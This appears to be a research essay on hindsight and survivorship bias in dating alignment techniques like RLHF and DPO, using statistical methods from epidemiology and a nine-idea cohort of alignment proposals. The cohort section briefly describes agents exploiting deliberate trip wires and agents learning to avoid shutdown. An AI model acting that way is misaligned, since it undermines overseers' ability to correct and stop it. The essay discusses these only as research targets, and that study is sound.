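Documents from before RLHF's success are a useful check, because their authors could not know how things would turn out.

Knox and Stone wanted people without technical training to pass on their knowledge quickly. They noted that learning from scratch can wear out a physical robot, or lose a lot of money where mistakes are expensive. As an extension, they proposed combining the trainer's feedback with the task's own reward, using an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues later did the opposite, removing clues to the goal that did not come from people.

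Akrour and colleagues wanted robot swarms to learn without a simulator, because they thought a good one was unlikely to exist "anytime soon". Their main challenge was to limit the expert's work to between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings. InstructGPT's reward model used comparisons on 33,000 prompts.

Akrour and colleagues in Paris also thought their approach had an advantage over policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust a policy in whatever direction raises its score. Such methods can get stuck on behaviour that no small change improves, and the group thought an expert's continuing feedback could help a robot avoid this. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods for their system. So in 2011 the Paris group had one of the central ideas of RLHF, but saw policy gradient methods, which RLHF later relied on, as a rival approach.

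Christiano and colleagues had aims much closer to RLHF's later use. They wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it, and they wanted non-experts to be able to teach it at low cost. They thought communicating people's real objectives to AI systems would be a significant step towards dealing with misalignment.

Even so, their opening examples were a robot cleaning a table and a robot scrambling an egg. They described their work as part of a recent trend of scaling up ways of learning from people, including imitation and inferring rewards from demonstrations. They left it to later work to find a better way to choose which clips to show people. A reader in 2017 could have learned from the paper that the method was promising, but would have had little reason to expect it to be used to train a popular chatbot five years later.

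Citations can show how much attention RLHF received before it succeeded, but only if the count stops before June 2017. A total that includes the years since ChatGPT partly measures RLHF's fame. The 2017 paper's references give a small sample of the earlier record. Of the ten works that Christiano and colleagues listed on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, two came from 2011, three from 2012, one from 2013, one from 2015 and three from 2016. This looks like a small field with steady activity, not one visibly building towards a breakthrough. However, Christiano and colleagues chose these works for their relevance to their own project.

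Neither of the 2011 papers cited TAMER, so people working on a closely related problem three years later did not treat it as the start of their subject. This is further evidence that not everyone could see its value, though it doesn't show that the idea was poor.

### When later knowledge is legitimate

A historian might object that later knowledge is an advantage rather than a bias. Researchers in 2011 could not know that reward models and comparisons would matter, but we do, because people built working systems with them. A historian who ignored that knowledge would have to consider a robotic dog as relevant to ChatGPT as the Paris paper.

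Fischhoff accepted part of this argument. A judge who knows of four nearly identical wars, two of which the Gurkas won, can reasonably raise her estimate of their chances above 50 percent after learning that they won a fifth. She may also learn which conditions matter in such wars. Fischhoff later wrote in *Hindsight bias* that his contribution had been to devise tasks that separated the bias from genuine learning. The false endings help separate the two, because a student who raised their estimate of the Gurkas' chances after a false report of victory had learned nothing true about that war.

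Roese and Vohs distinguish proper and improper uses of later knowledge by their purpose. A doctor should use a new X-ray that clearly shows a tumour to treat the patient, but not to conclude that another doctor ought to have seen the tumour on an earlier X-ray that looked normal. Similarly, an analyst may use InstructGPT's success to decide which parts belong in the definition of RLHF, but not to decide what a researcher in 2008 would have understood.

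Some criteria for an origin are therefore less prone to hindsight bias than others. To find the first full combination, an analyst can define the technique with today's knowledge and then check whether each old system had the parts. To find the first statement, she has to imagine what a skilled researcher could have built from a paper at the time, a task very close to the one Mandel's jurors got wrong. Causal influence falls in between, because citations and acknowledgements are records from the time, but the analyst decides which ones to look for.

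Even legitimate use of later knowledge has a weakness, because the parts of a technique that seem to matter can change. In 2022 a reward model looked essential, but a year later DPO did without one. Someone tracing the ancestry of DPO might therefore prefer the German paper of 2011, which also had no reward model, to the Paris paper of the same year. Another change in technique could reverse that preference again.

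### Dating by people who do not know the outcome

Since warnings do little, the most direct safeguard is to keep the outcome from the people who judge the early work. Mandel (2007), in *Patently Non-Obvious II*, recommended bifurcating decisions about obviousness, which means splitting them in two. An analyst could split the dating of a technique in a similar way:

1. She writes down which parts define the technique, using everything now known about it.
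2. She draws papers at random from the conferences of the period, adds the candidates for the origin, and removes names and dates.
3. Raters who do not know which ideas succeeded describe each paper's central idea, what its authors wanted it for, and what someone would still have to invent before it became useful.
4. Someone else compares these descriptions with the definition and picks the earliest paper that matches.

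The random papers are important because raters who saw only TAMER, the two papers from 2011 and the one from 2017 could infer from the selection where to look. The raters could also estimate each idea's chances of success, which would give the analyst a rough measure of how promising TAMER looked beside its competitors.

The main difficulty is finding raters. Anyone who knows enough about machine learning to understand the Paris paper has almost certainly heard of RLHF, and will recognise a score learned from comparisons. Raters could be asked to forget what they know, but that instruction failed with Fischhoff's students. Dating techniques blind would work better for less famous ones, or with experts from a neighbouring field such as statistics, who might understand the mathematics without knowing the history. But those experts could miss how difficult a step was for someone in machine learning.

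An analyst can't rely on expertise to protect raters who know the outcome from hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs report that a 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise with less bias, while a 2004 meta-analysis that defined expertise more strictly found no link. Mandel's *A Nonobvious Comparison* compared patent office and court decisions on obviousness, and found only some potential support for the view that technical training slightly reduces the bias.

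In that comparison, decision-makers in similar positions also reached different conclusions strikingly often, a problem that blinding would not solve. Mandel points out that neither Congress nor the courts have ever defined "obvious", and raters would be just as free to disagree about a phrase like "central idea". An analyst should therefore use several raters for each paper and report how far their answers differ. If half of them think that TAMER contains the core of RLHF and half do not, reporting that split is more honest than giving a single date.

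An analyst working alone can try an easier method, which psychologists call considering the opposite, by explaining how a different outcome could have come about. In one study, physicians who knew a patient's final diagnosis showed less hindsight bias if they had to give a reason for each competing diagnosis, though some bias remained. For RLHF, the analyst could write a short history in which demonstrations had won, and another in which advice had. If she can easily find a 2008 paper to start each history, TAMER's fit with the real outcome is less impressive.

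Experts disagree about how well such methods work. Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. Roese and Vohs nevertheless say that considering the opposite is consistently effective, and one method can work even if the average attempt does not. Roese and Vohs recommend stopping at two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of more may take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened, which makes the bias worse.

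For ideas that appear in 2026, analysts can write down now what each idea's central claim is, what it still needs and how likely it is to succeed. Then nobody will have to reconstruct those judgements from memory in ten years.

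## Survivorship bias in counting only adopted ideas

Raters who did not know the outcome could judge RLHF's early papers more fairly, but people would still be studying RLHF only because it succeeded. Survivorship bias is the error of treating the successful cases as if they were all the cases. Wissner-Gross chose six highly publicised advances, and RLHF, Constitutional AI and DPO all helped produce well-known models. Lists like these make success look more likely than it is because they leave out ideas that will never pay off, and faster than it is because they leave out ideas that will pay off later. Sparse autoencoders, for example, could still turn out to be either kind.

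### Lags that have not finished

Statisticians call the omission of late successes right truncation. A case enters the data only if its payoff came before the date of the study, which leaves out long lags. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) illustrates this with a sample of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March could be in the sample only if they died in less than 16 days. For someone who fell ill on 31 March, the limit was five days. The sample therefore contains too many quick deaths, and the most recent patients seem to have died fastest even if the disease has not changed.

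The effect can be large enough to matter. In *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks*, the average time from infection with COVID-19 to symptoms was 3.49 days before correction for truncation and 4.69 days after. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, note that the uncorrected figure would have suggested a quarantine of 10 days instead of 14. They also cite work showing that ignoring truncation can make the average delay look up to 50 percent too short in a fast-growing epidemic with long delays.

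Survivorship bias also affects estimates for alignment techniques. Counted from their latest start dates, RLHF took 4.6 years to pay off, Constitutional AI 0.3 and DPO 0.6. These lags are poor evidence that ideas now pay off much faster, because they cover only ideas that have already succeeded. Constitutional AI dates from December 2022, so by October 2026 no idea of the same age could have a recorded lag longer than 3 years and 10 months. An idea from 2022 that needs ten years would not be counted yet. Some of the apparent speedup may be real, since both newer techniques built on RLHF.

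### A worked example

Suppose researchers published 100 ideas 15 years ago, and all of them will eventually pay off. Their lags follow an exponential distribution, which means that an idea still waiting has the same chance of paying off in the next year however old it is. The true average lag is 20 years. If m is the true average and t is the age of the ideas, the share that has paid off is

share = 1 − exp(−t/m)

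Here exp(−15/20) is about 0.472, so about 53 of the 100 ideas have paid off. Their average lag is

observed mean = m − t · exp(−t/m) / (1 − exp(−t/m))

which gives 20 − 15 × 0.472 / 0.528, or about 6.6 years. The other 47 ideas have already waited 15 years and will wait another 20 on average, so their lags will average 35 years. All 100 lags together average 20. An analyst who saw only the 53 successes would think that ideas pay off three times as fast as they do.

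She could not fix this by multiplying her result by three, because the observed average hardly changes with the true one:

| True average lag, in years | Share paid off after 15 years | Average lag of those ideas, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 5.7 |
| 20 | 53% | 6.6 |
| 40 | 31% | 7.0 |
| 100 | 14% | 7.3 |

However slow the ideas are, the last column stays below 7.5, half of the 15 years. An observed average of about 7 years could therefore come from a true average of 20 years or 100. The share of ideas that has paid off varies much more, but an analyst who has only a list of successes cannot calculate it without knowing how many ideas there were to begin with.

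Suppose that half of the ideas will never pay off, while the rest have the same lags as before. After 15 years, about 26 of the 100 have paid off instead of 53. Their average lag is still 6.6 years, because it excludes the failures. The analyst could not tell from the lags on this shorter list that half of all ideas fail.

Real lags are unlikely to follow an exponential distribution. A new idea rarely becomes useful in its first month, and its chances of doing so may rise sharply when a missing part becomes available, as they did for RLHF. A different distribution would change the numbers but not the direction of the error, because removing the longest lags always lowers the average.

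### Using the unfinished cases

An analyst can avoid right truncation by listing ideas when they appear and following all of them. Charniga and colleagues call this a forward cohort. In a backward cohort, the researcher starts from events such as payoffs and looks up when each case began. For epidemic delays, they recommend analysing forward cohorts where possible.

Some ideas in a forward cohort will still be waiting when the study ends. Their lags are *censored*, meaning that the analyst knows only that each lag is longer than the idea's present age. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who outlive a study, uses this partial information. For exponential lags, the calculation is simple:

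estimated average lag = total years that all ideas have waited / number of payoffs

In the example where every idea eventually succeeds, the 53 successes waited about 350 years in total, and the 47 unfinished ideas have waited 705 years so far. Dividing the combined 1,055 years by the 53 successes gives an average of about 20 years, which is correct.

The Kaplan–Meier method does not assume a particular distribution of waiting times. Each time an idea pays off, the analyst counts the ideas that were still waiting when they reached that age. If there were ten, she reduces the estimated share still waiting by a tenth. A recent idea that has not yet paid off counts up to its present age and then leaves the calculation, without being treated as a failure. This lets her combine ideas from different years.

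Neither method works with a list of successes alone. Seaman and colleagues describe techniques for truncated data, some of which run the Kaplan–Meier calculation backwards in time. But without further assumptions, these techniques recover only the distribution of lags up to the longest the study could have observed. The share of all cases with lags that short could be anywhere from almost none to all. Even a curve that fits the data well can't establish this share, because an analyst can check the fit only over the period she has observed.

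Even a complete forward cohort does not show which unfinished ideas are merely late. If half of the 100 ideas will never pay off, the formula above gives an average lag of about 49 years, because it treats the failures as very slow successes. After 15 years, the two possibilities look almost the same:

| Years since publication | Payoffs if half succeed, after 20 years on average | Payoffs if all succeed, after 49 years on average |
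|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 16 | 14 |
| 15 | 26 | 26 |
| 60 | 48 | 71 |

Medical statisticians have the same difficulty with patients who may be cured. They use a *cure model*, which divides the patients into those who will never relapse and those who will:

S(t) = (1 − p) + p · Sᵤ(t)

For ideas, S(t) is the share still waiting after t years, p is the share that will eventually pay off, and Sᵤ(t) is the share of those eventual successes still waiting. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* that the model gives a valid estimate of p only if the study lasts long enough for essentially all the eventual events to happen. Before then, the ideas still waiting could be ones that will pay off later or ones that never will.

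Mudunkotuwa and colleagues use data from a leukaemia trial in which some patients were followed for about 7.3 years. The curve of patients without a relapse or other bad outcome was flat for more than a year at the end, a sign that most of those left might be long-term survivors. When they cut the same data off after one year, the curve was still falling. But *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that judging a flat stretch by eye can lead researchers to overestimate the share cured. An analyst of alignment ideas could similarly take a few years without new adoptions as proof that the remaining ideas had failed.

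One rule that Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe requires Sᵤ(t) to be less than 5 percent of S(t) at the end of the study. In the example where half the ideas fail, Sᵤ(t) is 64 percent of S(t) after 15 years and would not fall below 5 percent until the ideas were about 73 years old. To estimate sooner what share of alignment ideas fail, an analyst has to judge each idea on its merits or borrow a figure from another field.

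### Medical discoveries followed forward and traced back

Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and her colleagues have traced medical research both forward and backward in time. The forward study, *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003), found 101 articles from 1979 to 1983 that clearly promised a new treatment or means of prevention. By October 2002, 27 of the technologies described in them had reached a published randomised trial, and 19 had a positive one. Five were licensed for clinical use, and doctors used only one of those extensively.

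Five years later, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and three colleagues started from successes. They chose treatments claimed to be effective in a study from 1990 to 2004 that was cited at least 1,000 times. *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), a blog post on the research, reports that 32 treatments qualified. According to Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*, which quotes the paper, the median time from the first description of a treatment to its first highly cited study was 24 years. The middle half of the lags ran from 14 to 44 years.

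The 2008 figures would give a misleading forecast for the 2003 cohort, whose discoveries were roughly 19 to 24 years old when the study ended. If they had all followed the same schedule as the later study's successes, between a quarter and a half of them, or about 25 to 50, would have succeeded by then. Only five had a licence, but a licence is a stricter test than a much-cited claim of effectiveness. A positive randomised trial is a closer match, and 19 discoveries had one. The cohort still fell short of the forecast by that measure, but by less than when counting licences.

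The two studies describe different discoveries, but people sometimes combine their results. Weber (2013), in *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine*, writes that only 25 percent of the promising articles led to a clinical trial after 20 years and that research that does reach patients takes a median of 24 years to do so. The 27 technologies that reached a trial all did so in less than 24 years, since the study didn't last longer than that. The median of 24 years comes from different treatments, which the researchers had selected because they became famous. A funder could easily misread the two figures as a 25 percent chance of success after a typical wait of 24 years.

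In the forward study, technologies that had not led to a published study in people within 10 to 12 years were unlikely to lead to one later. If alignment ideas behaved the same way, an idea with no serious test after 12 years would probably be a failure rather than a slow success. That is a big assumption, because several alignment ideas have had to wait for better language models, and medical discoveries do not usually depend on computers becoming thousands of times more powerful.

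The 5 percent success rate is for promises in leading journals, not for new ideas in general. In *Materializing research promises*, Ioannidis suggests that basic scientists may often have made such promises too early. Industry involvement was the strongest predictor of a trial, and the process was about eight times faster when an author came from industry. This may be because companies had the money to continue, or because they had joined the projects most likely to work.

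The backward study has problems beyond truncation. According to the blog post, the study's threshold of 1,000 citations excluded bone marrow transplants, important antibody treatments for cancer and all gene tests. Later studies also wholly or partly contradicted the claims for some of the treatments it did include. Those treatments had a median lag of 44 years, compared with 17 for the rest. Vitamin E, for example, had been available for decades before researchers claimed implausibly large benefits for it in the 1990s. An analyst of alignment techniques could make the same mistake by recording a payoff for an old idea based on an impressive result that later fails.

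### A small alignment cohort

Nobody seems to have followed a large group of alignment ideas forward in this way, but a small cohort shows what the work involves. The best sources are lists that people made before they knew what would succeed. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described five problems and suggested several approaches to each. Three of its suggestions are in the cohort:

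- An *impact penalty* lowers an agent's reward for disturbing its surroundings, so that a cleaning robot does not knock over a vase to finish faster.
- A *trip wire* is a weakness that developers leave in a system on purpose and monitor. An agent that exploits it is probably pursuing the wrong goal.
- *Reward learning from few labels* lets an agent see its true reward on only a small fraction of occasions and predict it on the rest.

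The other six ideas come from separate papers. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which treats a person and a robot as partners in a game. Both want to achieve the person's goal, but only the person knows it, so the robot has a reason to observe and learn. The same year, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed *safe interruptibility*, which changes how an agent learns so that being switched off does not lead it to avoid or seek interruptions. The 2017 paper on learning from comparisons and the 2018 paper on debate are also in the cohort.

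The last two ideas date from late 2018. In *iterated amplification*, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts that copies of a model can answer. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats with harder questions. In *recursive reward modelling*, AI systems trained on human feedback help people judge the next, more capable system.

The table gives each idea's status in 2025 and 2026. An idea counts as adopted if developers use it to train or check released models, and as partly adopted if they use only some of it or use it for a different purpose. It counts as open if research continues without any such use, and as dropped if work on the original proposal has largely stopped.

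| Idea | Proposed | Status | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact penalties | June 2016 | Open | Tests in small simulated worlds; no known use in a released language model | Little recent progress, so perhaps dropped |
| Trip wires | June 2016 | Partly adopted | Anthropic's hacking exercise with no permitted solution | A test, not a guard on a working system; no known link to the 2016 paper |
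| Reward learning from few labels | June 2016 | Adopted | InstructGPT's reward model scored responses that nobody had labelled | Possibly the same idea as learning from comparisons |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | June 2016 | Open | A 2025 experiment with an assistant in the game Minecraft | Chatbots that ask about a user's aims do something similar by other means |
| Safe interruptibility | June 2016 | Dropped | No known use in a released model | Research on shutting AI systems down continues |
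| Learning from comparisons | June 2017 | Adopted | RLHF in InstructGPT and ChatGPT | Disagreement over whether it made systems safer |
| Debate | May 2018 | Open | Experiments with language models and human judges | Influenced Constitutional AI, so perhaps partly adopted |
| Iterated amplification | October 2018 | Open | OpenAI's 2021 work on summarising books in parts | The splitting of tasks is now common, so perhaps partly adopted |
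| Recursive reward modelling | November 2018 | Partly adopted | Models that OpenAI trained in 2024 to help people find errors in code | Only one round of help, not a series |

Two of the nine ideas count as adopted, two as partly adopted, four as open and one as dropped. These judgements rely on public accounts, and developers do not disclose everything about how they train their models. Debate, for example, would have a different status if a developer were using it without having announced it.

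Debate is one open idea that has made progress. In 2018 the judge was a program looking at a few pixels. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges picked the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate. This is good evidence that debate can help people judge answers, but it doesn't measure whether debate reduces the resources needed to make a released model safe.

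Showing that researchers are still working on an idea is harder than showing that developers have adopted it. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), a forum post by an academic researcher, lists debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling as research topics. But the writer calls the list a rough attempt, probably biased towards familiar areas, and an idea can stay on such lists long after most people have stopped working on it. Researchers seldom announce that they have given up on an idea. Even in medicine, where researchers have to register many studies, failures are published late. According to Morris and colleagues, trials with negative or null results took six to eight years to be published, compared with four to five for positive ones.

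The two adopted ideas took an average of 5.1 years to pay off, if the payoff date is January 2022. The waiting times for all nine ideas add up to about 76 years. Dividing that total by the two payoffs, as in the formula for censored lags, gives an estimated average lag of 38 years. If reward learning from few labels is really the same idea as learning from comparisons, there was only one payoff and the estimate rises to 70 years. If the two partly adopted ideas count as payoffs, dated to 2024 and 2026, it falls to 18 years. These figures show how much a lag based on two successes leaves out, and how far a few doubtful judgements can move the result in such a small cohort, but none of them is a usable forecast.

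The cohort also has some survivorship bias. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" made many more than three suggestions, and researchers posted other proposals in those years that few people remember. Most of the nine ideas here are well known in 2026, so the share adopted is probably too high. A better cohort would include every proposal in a list from the time, chosen without regard to what happened next.

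One such list is *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), the third in a yearly series on what researchers in the field are doing. Its writers say they are not specialists in most of the areas and spent only about two hours on each entry, so their descriptions need checking. But someone could take every entry from one year's review, record its status each year afterwards, and have a prospective cohort by the 2030s.

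### Errors in opposite directions

Right truncation makes lags look shorter, and searching for early ancestors makes them look longer. In the 2008 medical study, for example, the median lag rose slightly, from 24 years to 27, when Contopoulos-Ioannidis and her colleagues counted from the first drug in the same wider class instead of from the treatment itself.

In the worked example, truncation reduced an average lag of 20 years to 6.6. Suppose the analyst also dates every success from an ancestor of the idea. If the ancestors are 8.8 years older than the ideas, which is the gap between TAMER and the 2017 paper, her average rises to 15.4 years, which is still too short. If they are 15.9 years older, which is the gap between the 2007 formula and DPO, it rises to 22.5 years, which is too long. She cannot tell from her average which error is larger, and the two could cancel by chance.

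Correcting one error without the other can make the result worse. The analyst's average of 22.5 years is only 2.5 years too high. Removing the ancestors but keeping her list of successes would bring it back down to 6.6 years, while correcting for truncation but keeping the ancestors would raise it to almost 36.

A growing field adds to the pressure towards short lags. Charniga and colleagues explain that while an epidemic is growing, recent infections are overrepresented among the people who have just developed symptoms, so delays traced backwards look too short. The same would happen with ideas. For exponential lags, if the number of new ideas grows steadily at a rate g, the average lag traced back from this year's payoffs is

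backward mean = 1 / (1/m + g)

Suppose the true average is 20 years and researchers publish 10 percent more ideas each year, which makes g about 0.095. The backward average is then about 7 years, even if the analyst finds every payoff and dates each idea perfectly. In a shrinking field, the backward average would be too long. Charniga and colleagues warn against correcting the same data for both truncation and growth, because the two corrections overlap and can make the final estimate too long.

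### Whether successes are the right sample

A funder might reply that she already knows many ideas fail and only wants to know how long the successful ones take. A sample of successes seems exactly right for that question.

Counting only successful ideas would give the right average delay if every idea that is going to succeed had already done so. Otherwise, it leaves out the late successes. In the example where half the ideas fail, the eventual successes take 20 years on average, but those that have succeeded by year 15 took an average of only 6.6. Similarly, Seaman and colleagues point out that a sample of people who have already died of COVID-19 contains too many short intervals, even when compared only with people who will eventually die of the disease.

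The error shrinks slowly as the ideas age. In the same example, the observed average would be 16.9 years when the ideas were 60 years old and 19.3 years when they were 100. The reply is therefore reasonable for a technology old enough that almost every idea has either succeeded or been abandoned, but the oldest ideas in the alignment cohort are ten years old.

A funder also has to choose ideas before she knows which will succeed, and early results may not help her much. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a review of 1,026 stroke treatments that researchers had tested in animals. The treatments that went on to human testing had reduced brain damage in animals about as much as the rest. Someone who studied only the treatments that advanced might have credited their progress to good animal results, without knowing that the others had done about as well.

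The successes so far do show how long an idea takes if it pays off within the period studied. That can help a funder with a deadline, provided she also knows how many ideas miss it. If half of the 100 ideas in the example never pay off, 26 succeed within 15 years, 20 of them within ten. She would conclude from the successes alone that about three in four ideas pay off within a decade, when only one in five of all the ideas she could have funded does.
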